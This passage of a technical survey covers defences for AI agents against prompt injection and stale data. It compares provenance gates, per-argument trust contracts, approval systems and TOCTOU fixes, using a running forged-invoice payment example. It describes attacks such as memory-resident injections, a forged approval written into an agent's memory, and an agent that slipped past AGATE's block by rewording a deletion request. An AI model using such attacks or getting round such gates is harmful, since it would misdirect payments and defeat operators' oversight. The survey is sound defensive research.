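PerMIT, the system by Jiang and colleagues, goes further and hides unapproved outside content in memory from the main model. The main model receives a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. A separate model without tools searches the memory. To use the content, the main model must send the handle to a confirmation gate, which shows a reviewer, either a person or another model, the exact text, its source and the user's original request. If the reviewer approves, PerMIT makes a trusted copy of the text for one named tool and leaves the original untrusted.

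Jiang and colleagues proved two properties in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something a reviewer approved for that tool. Second, untrusted memory can influence the main model only through what the gate displays and what the reviewer decides. The proofs cover only one user, but unlike Louck's computer check, they cover runs of any length. Neither proof establishes that an approved value is true, and both assume that the source labels are correct and the display is accurate. The first also assumes that reviewers approve only what the user intends.

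An approval also lasts longer than in TMA-NM. It covers a value and a tool, but not the amount, the purpose or the date. If someone approves an account number for paying one supplier, the agent can later send a different amount to the same account, or use it for another supplier, without a new approval. This saves work, but Louck's single-use approvals are safer for payments.

In tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that stay dormant in memory until a later session, 80% of the attacks succeeded against some undefended agents. With PerMIT and a language model as the reviewer, none succeeded. Even when the gate approved everything, at most 10% succeeded, so much of the protection in this test came from other parts of the design.

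Users can also share approvals. Once enough of them have approved the same text for the same tool, others can use it without reviewing it again. Jiang and colleagues submitted 12 poisoned entries to communities of up to 90 agents, and none gained enough approvals. In each of these experiments, however, a single family of models both wrote and reviewed the shared entries. The researchers' simulations show that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. For example, ten copies of one model may all approve the same forged invoice.

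## Checking the record before the agent acts

A provenance record can prevent a fraudulent payment only if a gate checks it and can stop the payment. The gate runs outside the model, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make the model skip the check.

The provenance check has to run before the tool does. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates pre-action denial, which prevents an action, from post-action denial, which lets the action happen and withholds the result from the agent. Withholding a result can keep a confidential file away from the model, but it can't undo a payment the tool has already made.

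### The steps of a gate

Suppose the third agent has read payments.csv and requests a payment. A gate could handle the request like this:

1. Hold the request, and note the tool, its arguments and the file they came from.
2. Compute the digest of payments.csv from the file itself, and use it to look up the signed statement.
3. Verify the signature, and check that this signer may make this kind of statement.
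4. Check that the statement belongs to this month's payments and has not expired.
5. Look up the statement for each input file, and keep going back until every path ends at a source, such as a web address or a member of staff.
6. Compare the sources of each value with the company's rule for that use.
7. Allow the request, refuse it, ask a person, or restrict it, for example by preparing a draft payment that finance has to release.
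8. Save the decision with the evidence behind it.

If a step fails, the gate refuses by default. Step 2 uses the file itself because an agent could otherwise present a genuine statement about a different file. In Kainan and Hershman's design, the gate likewise obtains the commit's identifier independently and compares it with the one in the statement. It also recomputes the digest of every session log that the statement cites.

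*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a stricter version for high-risk actions, which the agent can't carry out itself. The agent declares the action to a central hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of facts to confirm. The agent then collects a signed confirmation of each fact from a separate service. For a payment, the supplier registry might confirm the account number and the accounting system might confirm the debt. Each confirmation contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old one. The hub verifies all the confirmations and applies a fixed policy.

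This works only if the services are right about the facts they sign. The hub also doesn't check whether the declared action is what the user wanted. Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no tests of how many attacks it stops.

### The same source, two uses

Step 6 needs a rule for each use of a source. Fan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a summary of a web page to the user's boss. The task requires the page to influence the text of the email, but the page must not determine the recipient.

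A gate that gives the whole call a single label can't always distinguish a legitimate email from an attacker's. The proof compares two runs. In the first, the user supplies the recipient and an untrusted web page supplies the text. In the second, the page supplies both. Both calls contain untrusted data, so a gate that checks only for that can't treat them differently. It must either block the legitimate email or send the attacker's.

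PACT avoids this by giving each tool a contract with an entry for every argument. The entry assigns one of six roles:

- **target**: a destination, such as a recipient, an account or a web address
- **command**: something to execute
- **credential**: a password or other secret
- **content**: text to pass along
- **selector**: a choice of object, such as a file number
- **control**: a setting, such as whether to overwrite a file

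Before the tool runs, PACT checks three conditions for each argument's value v:

τ(v) ≥ τ_min, O(v) ∩ F = ∅, B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

PACT runs three checks on each argument before a call. The value's trust level must reach the minimum for that argument. None of the value's sources may be on the argument's list of forbidden sources (F). Every obligation must be met, whether it is attached to the value (B) or added by the contract (R). If an argument fails any check and no certificate covers the failure, PACT blocks the call.

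Suppose the payment tool takes an account number, an amount and a reference text for the bank statement. The company's contract requires at least USER trust for the first two and accepts any source for the reference. The amount always comes from ledger.csv, which the company has labeled USER. The table compares PACT's decisions with two whole-call checks, one that refuses any call with untrusted data in it and one that accepts such calls:

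| Account number | Reference text | Strict whole-call check | Lenient whole-call check | Argument-level check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From finance's supplier list | From finance | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| From finance's supplier list | From the invoice | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| From the invoice | From the invoice | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| From the invoice, with a certificate after a phone call to the supplier | From the invoice | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

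The strict check refuses an ordinary payment because the invoice number in the reference came from the web. The lenient check pays the fraudster.

### How well PACT works with imperfect labels

The table is based on the assumption that the gate has the correct source for each value. Fan and colleagues first tested PACT under that assumption, on nine legitimate actions and eight attacks. PACT allowed all the legitimate actions and blocked all the attacks. They also tested their own simplified versions of the CaMeL and FIDES rules, without the rest of either system. The CaMeL rule blocked every attack but also blocked six legitimate actions. The FIDES rule blocked three legitimate actions and missed five attacks.

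They then ran the full system, which has to infer roles and sources, on AgentDojo with five models. PACT completed 18.6% to 46.4% of the 97 ordinary tasks, depending on the model, which was 2 to 15 percentage points below the same agent without a defense. CaMeL was 9 to 31 points below.

The benchmark is less informative about security because it has only 27 attack tasks, and the undefended agents already resisted all but one to three of them. In the paper's results table, PACT resists all 27 with every model, but the text reports 96.3% resistance for two of the models, which would mean one attack succeeded against each.

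On 20 real MCP tools, the automatic pipeline assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right source to 77.4%. Labeling targets as content weakened PACT more than random role errors did. PACT still stopped 88% of attacks when Fan and colleagues gave half the arguments a random wrong role, but only 40% when they labeled every target as content. A company should therefore probably write the contract for its payment tool by hand. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, writing the contracts took 75 minutes, and PACT blocked all 13 attacks without refusing any of the 267 legitimate calls.

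An attack can succeed even when every provenance label is correct. Suppose a forged invoice leads the agent to pay the wrong supplier, using an account number from finance's own list. PACT allows the call because the number is trusted. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests 50 attacks of this kind, and a gate that checked only provenance let all 50 through. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each important argument with what the user requested, and stopped all 50. Across 200 attacks, the success rate fell from 50.5% to 12.0%, and every remaining success changed the content of a message or file rather than its destination.

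That test was synthetic, and the researchers supplied the correct user intent. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, IntentFlow stopped all 20 attacks but completed only 75% of the ordinary tasks. A simple list of permitted values, modeled on a system called Progent, stopped 19 attacks and completed every ordinary task.

### Learning from earlier runs

Somebody has to write PACT's contracts or check the ones it generates. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, instead derive the limits from records of legitimate runs. Their system adds fields to every tool call in which the model has to name the source of each argument. It removes these fields before the tool runs and then applies up to three checks:

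1. A conventional machine-learning classifier estimates how likely the call is to be malicious. It uses 17 features, such as the number of sensitive arguments from untrusted sources. The system allows the call if the estimate is below 33% and blocks it at 66% or above.
2. For calls in between, it looks up sensitive values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
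3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It sees the user's request, the call and short excerpts from any untrusted sources.

A user might write "pay the bill from bills.txt", where the file contains a new account number. The classifier can't settle this case and the number isn't on the list, so the call goes to the judge. The judge is supposed to block the payment if the number comes from an instruction such as "use this account instead". But Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real and has the attacker's account number in the usual place. The attack in the payment example uses this kind of invoice.

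The researchers tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, 2,081 of which contained a successful attack. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs, and the judge handled only 3.1% of the decisions. The results were worse on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which often leave important details to an untrusted file. On runs it had not learned from, the system blocked 91% to 93% of attacks but allowed only 69% to 87% of legitimate runs, depending on whether the first check used the classifier or a set of rules. The abstract gives better figures, 94.3% and 95.1%, but these come from fitting the rules to the same runs used for testing. The researchers defend this as a fair comparison with systems whose policies cover the whole environment in advance.

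The model that drives the agent also reports the sources, so they are what K-Dense calls declared links. Agent-Sentry searches untrusted text for each value, so it can detect when an agent attributes an account number to the user but the number also appears in an email. The search works less well if the agent has changed the value. Sequeira and colleagues want a more reliable way to track sources, and the harness or kernel records described earlier could supply part of it.

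### Keeping permission separate from data

A company may let an agent use the payment tool without approving every payment. It may also let the agent read a file without letting it send the contents elsewhere. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, check these permissions separately, with fixed rules and no language model:

- **Authorization.** The operator must have allowed the tool, or the harness must have recorded an approval for this exact request.
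- **Data.** AGATE saves fingerprints of what the agent reads and compares them with what it sends out. A match can block the request, depending on the source and the destination.
- **Known patterns.** Some command forms, such as deleting logs, are always forbidden.

A ledger also records the targets the agent has tried to affect. If the agent tries to send a second payment to the same account, AGATE requests another approval, even if the amount is different. The ledger covers only one session, so it would not detect someone reusing last month's payments.csv in a new session.

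In one test, an agent could issue refunds only with standing approval from the user, and an attacker had written such an approval into the agent's memory file. AGATE refused the refund because it accepts approvals only from the harness. If the operator had allowed the refund tool in general, only the data check could have stopped the refund.

The data check was easy to get around. In another test, AGATE blocked an agent's request to permanently delete emails with a simulated tool. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and AGATE allowed the new request because it no longer matched the saved text.

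Zhang and colleagues collected 153 attack sequences, but they ran most of them without AGATE to study how agents behave, and they don't report what share of attacks AGATE blocked overall. The closest evidence comes from 12 scenarios with business tools. Agents called the targeted tool in all 12 on a platform where AGATE only recorded its findings, and in 2 on a platform where it could block calls. One of those two calls was legitimate. AGATE may not account for the whole difference, because the platforms also differed.

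It is also unclear how much AGATE disrupts ordinary work. It refused at least one request in 6 of 11 legitimate file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals involved normal reuse of a file's contents, and two came from confusing files with similar names. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. A real supplier's invoice would cause the same difficulty, because AGATE cannot distinguish copying its account number into a payment from copying a fraudster's.

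### Requiring steps in the right order

Some rules require one action to happen before another. For example, developers often tell coding agents to run the tests before committing a change. Zheng and colleagues found at least one rule about order or data flow in 81% of 64 popular projects. A gate that checks only tool calls can miss a violation, because the agent might make the commit by running a script it wrote.

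ActPlane enforces such rules in the kernel. Adapted to a Python project, the rule about tests looks like this:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

The first line applies to any process with the agent's label that starts `git commit`. Child processes inherit this label, so the rule also covers a script. The second line makes an exception if the tests have run and finished with exit code 0, which means they passed. The third requires that run to be more recent than the last change to any Python file:

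| Event | Has the latest code passed its tests? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits extract.py | No |
| The tests run and fail | No |
| The agent fixes the code, and the tests pass | Yes |
| The agent edits one more line | No |
| A script starts `git commit` | No, so ActPlane ends the process |

The agent also receives an explanation and can run the tests again. In ActPlane, `kill` ends a process after the operation, while `block` prevents the operation. For payments, the company would want `block`. A rule could deny any connection to the bank unless a checking program has approved payments.csv since the file last changed.

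An agent can add rules while it works, but it can't weaken the ones loaded before it started. It could still avoid the commit rule by using a different program to make commits. ActPlane also doesn't read file contents, so it can require a check of the account numbers but can't perform one.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 recorded runs, 114 of which broke a rule. They counted a violation as resolved if the agent went on to comply within five more steps:

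| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs handled wrongly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as three other systems, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine without explanations. The engine detected about three quarters of the violations with or without explanations, but when it gave only a generic error, the agent complied after fewer than a third of the detections. Nearly all of the 18 mistakes on compliant runs came from rules that a language model had translated too broadly.

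A second test used 361 workplace tasks that require the agent to do something unsafe, such as sending out passwords. Another model wrote the rules for each task using only the task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those, or 74%. The rules also triggered in 16% of the tasks where the unprotected agent had behaved safely. The danger was usually apparent from the task itself, so the result is little evidence of how well ActPlane would handle an innocent request that involves a forged file.

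### When there is no record

All these gates need information that will often be missing at first. The company has years of old files, its suppliers don't sign their invoices, and some of its tools don't record anything. Blocking every file without a record would stop work, but allowing those files through would let an attacker bypass the gate by removing the record.

Some software accepts missing evidence by default. Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if the check reports that it was skipped. Similarly, in-toto allows any file that a list of rules doesn't cover, unless the list ends with a rule that forbids the rest. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) notes that the in-toto specification warns about this but leaves the safer behavior off.

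An attacker who can't forge a valid record may be able to stop the work by damaging one, since the check would then refuse the file. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) considers this risk for a system that publishes data only after checking that it was written correctly. When a check fails, the system removes the unpublished files and keeps the failed result as evidence. An operator can then have the data read and checked again. In 8,000 trials without faults, the system never blocked correct data, so a refusal is a reason to investigate. Most refusals from a new provenance gate would instead come from harmless files that nobody had recorded, and staff might get used to overriding it.

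A less disruptive policy is to give a file without a record the lowest trust level, EXTERNAL. The agent can then summarize the file or quote it in a report, but can't take an account number from it. Removing a file's record never raises its trust. If the company also forbids specific sources, such as a known fraudulent website, a file with unknown sources must fail that check too. Otherwise, an attacker could hide the website by deleting the record.

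Files that existed before recording began need a starting record. For example, finance could review its supplier list on the day recording begins and sign the list's digest. The gate could then check that the list is the version finance reviewed, though the signature wouldn't show where the account numbers originally came from. Exempting every file dated before that day would be unsafe, because a program can change a file's date.

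The company could also run the gate for a few weeks without blocking anything, to find out which steps lack records. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recommends a separate "unevaluated" result for cases where a check produced no verdict. Counting these cases as passes would overstate the agents' reliability, and counting them as violations would understate it.

### Who may raise a file's trust

If the company never lets anyone raise the trust level of outside data, it can't pay a new supplier whose account number arrives on an invoice. Someone has to be able to approve the number, but it should not be the model, which may have read a forged invoice.

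*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose a value, but trusted code decides whether to release it. The code puts the value into a standard form, validates it and releases it for one field only. It can release narrow items such as a date range, a file path or an approval number. A paragraph of explanation remains ordinary data, even if the agent copies it into a new document.

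PACT's certificates also add to the record. If v is the account number and s is the company's phone-confirmation procedure, the certified value gets this label:

⟨O(v) ∪ {s}, min(τ_max, τ_cert(s)), B(v) \ {r}⟩

The record now lists the phone procedure alongside the original sources. The trust level can't exceed the certificate's limit or the procedure's own level. The call removes only the obligation it fulfilled, r. If the account later turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator can find both the original website and the procedure that approved the account.

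Approvals also differ in how long they last. In PerMIT, an approval lasts as long as the system's trusted copy of the value exists. AGATE's approvals cover one exact set of arguments and by default expire after 30 minutes or three uses. *APPA* (2026) is the strictest. Its approvals each permit one exact call, leave every label unchanged and give the agent no authority for later calls. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, within limits that the company sets beforehand.

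People also approve unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of them when they saw a conventional prompt. When they saw a display of the consequences, they approved 24.2%, but approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. With a chronological log of the same facts, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The study was too small to establish that the consequence display was better than the log.

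A later investigator therefore needs to know what the reviewer saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) observes that many companies handle approvals in a separate system, so the workflow's log may contain the decision but not the evidence behind it. The paper's design records the approval as part of the workflow and checks that it covers the pending action before the action takes effect. For the account number, such a record might contain these fields:

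```json
{
  "tool": "pay",
  "argument": "account",
  "value_sha256": "90d2...4ce1",
  "supplier": "Example Ltd",
  "payments_file_sha256": "a3f0...7d12",
  "screen_shown_sha256": "c41a...09be",
  "approved_by": "finance-07",
  "method": "phone call to the number on file",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The digest of the screen identifies exactly what the reviewer saw, as long as the company also keeps a copy of the screen. The service that displayed the request should write and sign this record. If the third agent could write the record, an attacker would only have to use a forged invoice to convince the agent that someone had already called the supplier.

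## Files that change between the check and the action

Suppose the payment tool takes a file's path and pays every row in the file. The gate has verified payments.csv and allowed the call, but another agent works in the same folder:

| Time | Event | Account number in payments.csv |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:00 | The gate reads payments.csv, and its digest matches the signed statement | The supplier's |
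| 9:30:02 | Another agent overwrites the file | A fraudster's |
| 9:30:05 | The payment tool opens payments.csv and pays | A fraudster's |

The gate's check was correct for the bytes it read, but the tool used different bytes. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, and they described it in Unix programs in the 1990s. A program would check who owned a file, and an attacker would make the path lead to another file before the program opened it.

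### Why agents widen the gap

If the gate runs automatically just before the tool, the gap between the check and the action may last only milliseconds. The gap is longer when the agent itself asks for the check, because the harness has to call the model again before the agent can act on the result. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single reasoning step typically takes 5 to 15 seconds. If a person has to approve the payment, the gap can last minutes or hours.

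Agents also share folders, as K-Dense's ten simultaneous chats do, so a file can change without an attack. Another agent might be rebuilding payments.csv after a correction to the ledger.

This problem has affected the agent harness OpenClaw. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) cites a March 2026 security advisory in which a user's approval of a command did not cover the contents of the script that the command ran. OpenClaw now refuses such commands unless it can tie the approval to exactly one local script file.

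### TOCTOU-Bench

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds only two on this problem. It names *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) as the first study dedicated to the problem in agents.

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and examined the correct sequence of calls for each. If one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed, they labeled the task vulnerable. By this standard, 56 of the 66 were. They then tried three defenses, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

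| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o lists risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor stops the agent before it completes one | Detected 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans |
| Tool fusing | Software turns a risky pair into one tool, with no model call in between | The average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

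With all three defenses, the share of executed runs containing such a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, 83% of the total. The combined test may have counted only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 of 66 is 12%. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs. The study didn't include any attacks, so it measures how often an agent relies on an old check, not how often someone could exploit that.

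### Web pages that change

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested changes that happen while an agent is planning. They ran ten open-source browser agents on nine pages built for the test and five real websites. On one page, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked.

All ten agents failed every case where a value changed or a time limit expired. Three resisted pop-ups and shifting layouts because they select a button by its identifier rather than its position on the screen. The identifier leads them to the right button, but the price next to it may still have changed.

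The researchers then added a monitor to one of the agents that had failed every case. It records changes to the page during planning and checks for them just before the action. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. With the monitor, none of the 14 cases caused a failure in ten runs each, whereas a warning in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action because browsers can't do both in one step. The monitor can also cancel harmless actions, for example when an advertisement refreshes.

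### Using the bytes that the gate checked

With files, the gate can remove the gap completely. It can read payments.csv into memory once, compute the digest from those bytes, and pass the same bytes to the payment tool instead of the path. Later edits to the file then don't affect the payment. The harness should pass the bytes directly, because a model that copies hundreds of rows into a tool call might change a digit.

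Many tools accept only a path, however, and some files are too large to hold in memory. In these cases, the gate can make a snapshot, a copy that nobody can change. It has to copy the file first and then check the copy, because another agent could alter the original between a check and a later copy. The agents must also lack permission to write to the snapshot. Marking it read-only isn't enough in a harness like K-Dense, where the agent has all the user's permissions and could remove the mark.

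*Proof-Gated Publication* adds a second check for data that a system is about to publish. The system recomputes the digests from the exact files it will publish, and doesn't publish them if any digest differs from the one it verified. It also refers to files by the identifiers of fixed versions, so a path can't later lead to different content. The second check requires reading the data again.

The payment tool could also verify the file itself. The gate would give it the path and the expected digest, and the tool would read the file once, compute the digest and pay only if the digests match. It must take the payments from the bytes it checked, because the file could change before a second read. This works well for a tool that the company wrote, but a vendor's tool may not accept a digest.

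Opening the file once and keeping it open gives weaker protection. A program accesses an open file through a handle, which refers to the file's inode rather than its name. If an attacker renames another file to payments.csv, the handle still refers to the original. But if another agent writes to the same inode, the tool's next read through the handle can return the new account number. Ordinary Linux file locks don't prevent this, because they only block programs that also try to acquire the lock.

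A snapshot, by contrast, can miss a legitimate correction. If finance corrects an account number at 9:31, a tool using a snapshot from 9:30 will pay the old account.

### Refusing a write if the version has changed

Databases can detect such corrections with version numbers. Every change to a supplier's record raises its version, and the database accepts a write only if the version hasn't changed since the agent read the record. The database checks the version and writes in a single step, so no other change can come between the two.

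Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When they forced a change between the check and the write, a separate check produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as no check. Making the version check part of the write produced no unsafe results.

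The version check also blocked 80% of the cases where the change was harmless. For example, correcting a supplier's phone number would stop a payment even though the account number was still right. The write can instead test the conditions that make it safe, such as "the account number is the one finance confirmed" and "this invoice is unpaid". In the experiment, that kind of check blocked no harmless cases and allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions it covered. But it missed all five of the hazards tested outside those conditions. For example, if nobody adds the condition "the supplier is not suspended", the tool will pay a suspended supplier.

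The version number should come from the harness, not the model. When the check used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If it saw version 17 but wrote 18, and a dangerous change then raised the record to 18, the check passed. The main test used models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen and Gemma models made this mistake much less often. But the harness served the original read and can save the number itself, so there is little reason to rely on any model for it.

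### Joining the check and the action

A single tool that verifies payments.csv and then pays would remove the model call between the two steps, but it might still leave a gap. Lilienthal and Hong's fused tools still left 0.08 seconds between steps, which is long enough for another program to write to the file. Closing the gap requires making the check and the action one transaction, which the database completes as a whole or not at all.

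Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, describe a system called WTB that does this. In one transaction, it checks that:

- everyone who contributed to the file still has permission
- the approval is for this exact version
- nobody has used the approval before

It then marks the approval as used and records the action. An approval for version 1 doesn't cover version 2 even if their bytes are identical, so a file that has been edited and then changed back needs a new approval.

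The researchers changed permissions while an agent's call was in progress, in 24 runs of WTB and two other systems with equivalent checks. The systems blocked publication in all 12 runs where the change was relevant and allowed it in the other 12.

A bank transfer takes place outside the company's database, so it can't be part of the same transaction. WTB reserves such an action under a unique key. The receiver has to check that the permission is still valid and accept each key only once. If the receiver's reply gets lost, WTB looks up the key before any retry, which prevents a double payment. This requires a bank that supports such keys and checks.

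### When the action reads other files too

The payment tool might also read limits.yml, a settings file that gives the amount above which a person must approve a payment. Someone could raise that limit without changing payments.csv, so every check on payments.csv would still pass.

Hossen measured how often this happens in the history of 20 public software projects. Each project had a main file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and that relied on other files in the project. Of the 542 commits that changed the main file or a file it relied on, 296 left the main file unchanged. These were all ordinary development, and one project accounted for 130 of them. In a local copy of another project, Hossen edited one line of a settings file and lowered the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero, without changing the policy file that a reviewer would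 have approved.

An approval can instead cover a digest of the whole set. In these projects, that would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten. Approving a snapshot of the entire project is simpler, but any later edit invalidates the approval.

Listing the right files is harder than computing their digest. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do both, and 61 of their 62 digests were correct for the files they had chosen. But two of the records for a cloud deployment had valid digests even though they left out all 42 files that define what the deployment creates. Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the digest and take the file list from the deployment tool's record of its inputs or from a list the project maintains and reviews.

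### Unchanged but out of date

A file can also become wrong without changing. Suppose the second agent writes payments.csv at 9:20, and at 11:00 the supplier sends a corrected invoice with a new account number. The script updates payee.csv, but nobody rebuilds payments.csv. The payments file is now stale because it still contains the old number, even though its digest and signature are still valid.

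K-Dense checks for a similar problem in its lab notebook. If an agent describes a figure in the notebook, then fixes a bug and regenerates the figure, the text still describes the old version. Brueckner and colleagues therefore have the software report each file as *current*, *stale* or *unverified*, and flag any citation older than the file's latest version. The software doesn't accept a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

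This status connects a note to the file it cites. The company would need to extend it to the inputs of payments.csv, for example with these rules:

| What the harness finds | Status of payments.csv |
|---|---|
| Every input still has the digest in the record | Current |
| At least one input has a different digest | Stale |
| No known difference, but it can't check every input | Unverified |

The signed statement for payments.csv lists the old digest of payee.csv, so the harness would now label payments.csv stale. The gate could refuse the payment until the second agent rebuilds payments.csv.

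### Finding every affected file

Checking only a file's direct inputs can miss a problem further back. If the corrected invoice has arrived but the script hasn't run yet, payee.csv is stale but its bytes haven't changed, so payments.csv would still match its direct inputs and look current.

The solution is to start from the changed file and follow the provenance graph forward. Suppose another agent has also used payments.csv to write a cash forecast, forecast.csv:

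1. The new invoice.pdf replaces the old one.
2. The record for payee.csv lists invoice.pdf as an input, so payee.csv is stale.
3. The record for payments.csv lists payee.csv, so payments.csv is stale.
4. The record for forecast.csv lists payments.csv, so forecast.csv is stale.
5. No record lists forecast.csv as an input, so the search ends.

The search doesn't reach ledger.csv because that file doesn't depend on the invoice. It would also find any payment order the third agent had already made from payments.csv, and someone would have to contact the bank about that order.

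Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, build this search into a digest. They use it for claims about software, such as "the tests pass", which can become false when code elsewhere changes. Applied to the payment files, the combined digest c would be:

c(payments.csv) = H(h(payments.csv) ‖ c(payee.csv) ‖ c(ledger.csv))

Here h is a file's own digest, and H computes a digest of everything in the parentheses. The value for payee.csv includes invoice.pdf in the same way, so replacing the invoice changes the combined digest of every file downstream. The harness would save c when the agent writes payments.csv and recompute it from the current files before a payment.

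Tiwari and colleagues compared three methods on five public code projects. Separate digests for each module (a folder of code) missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed a new check. A digest of the whole project missed none, but it required checking every claim again after every edit. The third method, a combined digest, also missed none and required new checks for 7.9% to 81.9% of claims, depending on the project.

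That accuracy depends on knowing all the dependencies. Software can find most code dependencies by reading import statements, but for the payment files it has to rely on the provenance record. If the extraction script also reads a settings file that is missing from the record, the software won't mark payee.csv as stale when that settings file changes.

The search can also mark files that don't need rebuilding. If the corrected invoice changes only the supplier's phone number, the script will produce the same payee.csv as before, and payments.csv doesn't need rebuilding. The company can avoid the extra work by rebuilding one file at a time and stopping when a new file has the same digest as the old one. This works for scripts that always produce the same output from the same input. A model may phrase a report differently each time, so the digest can change even when nothing important has,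 and the files that depend on the report then look stale.

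## What recording costs while the agent works

A gate can only use a record that exists before the action. If the second agent finishes payments.csv at 9:20:00 and the third agent requests a payment two seconds later, the recorder has two seconds to compute the digest and sign the statement. With synchronous recording, the agent waits until the record is complete, which slows every step and stops the work if the recorder hangs. With background recording, the agent continues working, but a crash can lose events that the recorder hasn't saved yet.

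A recording lag of a few seconds rarely matters for a later audit, but at a gate it can block a legitimate payment because the lookup finds no record. The company can avoid most of the waiting by recording reads and edits in the background and making only the gate wait. When the third agent requests a payment, the gate holds the request until the recorder has processed the last write to payments.csv.

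Agent-Warden already uses both modes. It updates marks during each file operation and builds the graph in the background. A rule that needs only the mark can therefore run immediately, but one that traces a file back through the graph has to wait. Building the graph also takes processor time, even though the agent doesn't wait for it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a cloud platform that runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine. Omega checks each tool call against a policy before forwarding it, but writes its log entries in batches to reduce delays when several agents run at once. A crash could therefore lose the entries for the latest calls after the tools have already acted. A company whose agents make payments would want each entry on disk before the payment goes through.

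### Measured overheads

The available figures measure several kinds of work. Agent-Warden and ActPlane track files and processes in the kernel. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Omega's figures cover policy checks and hardware attestation.

| System | Workload | Baseline | Added cost |
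|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files | The same work without the recorder | 0.2% to 3.5% run time and 0.6% to 3.7% system CPU time |
| ActPlane | Replay of 68 agent tool actions, with 32 rules | The same replay without ActPlane | 1.9% run time |
| ActPlane | Building the Linux kernel | The same build without ActPlane | 6.5% run time with 32 rules, up to 8.4% with 100 |
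| Aegis | 1,000 tool calls in a row | None, since the figure is a time per call | 8.3 ms for the median call, 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Omega, policy check | Tool calls in simulated attacks | A model request of about 1.67 seconds | 39.8 ms, or 2.4% |
| Omega, attestation | Average of 100 runs | None, since the figures are absolute times | 8.3 s for the platform, 15.6 s for the model, 1.6 s for the agent and about 0.2 s for input and output |

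These percentages don't show which system is most efficient, because each depends on how long the work takes without the recorder. In ActPlane's tests, opening a file took 0.58 microseconds normally and 6.92 with 32 rules, about twelve times as long. The same number of rules slowed the agent replay by only 1.9%, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the pauses while the agent waits for its model. They measured only runs in which the agent triggered no rule, so the figures leave out the time it takes to stop an action and explain why.

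Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between rounds. On the AMD computer, one version of Agent-Warden added an average of 0.2% to the running time, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points over 90 rounds. Both versions added 3.5%, or about 0.3 milliseconds per cycle, on the slower ARM computer, where the workload took 8.3 seconds without the recorder. Cui and colleagues did not time the separate stages, so the results don't explain why the overhead varied.

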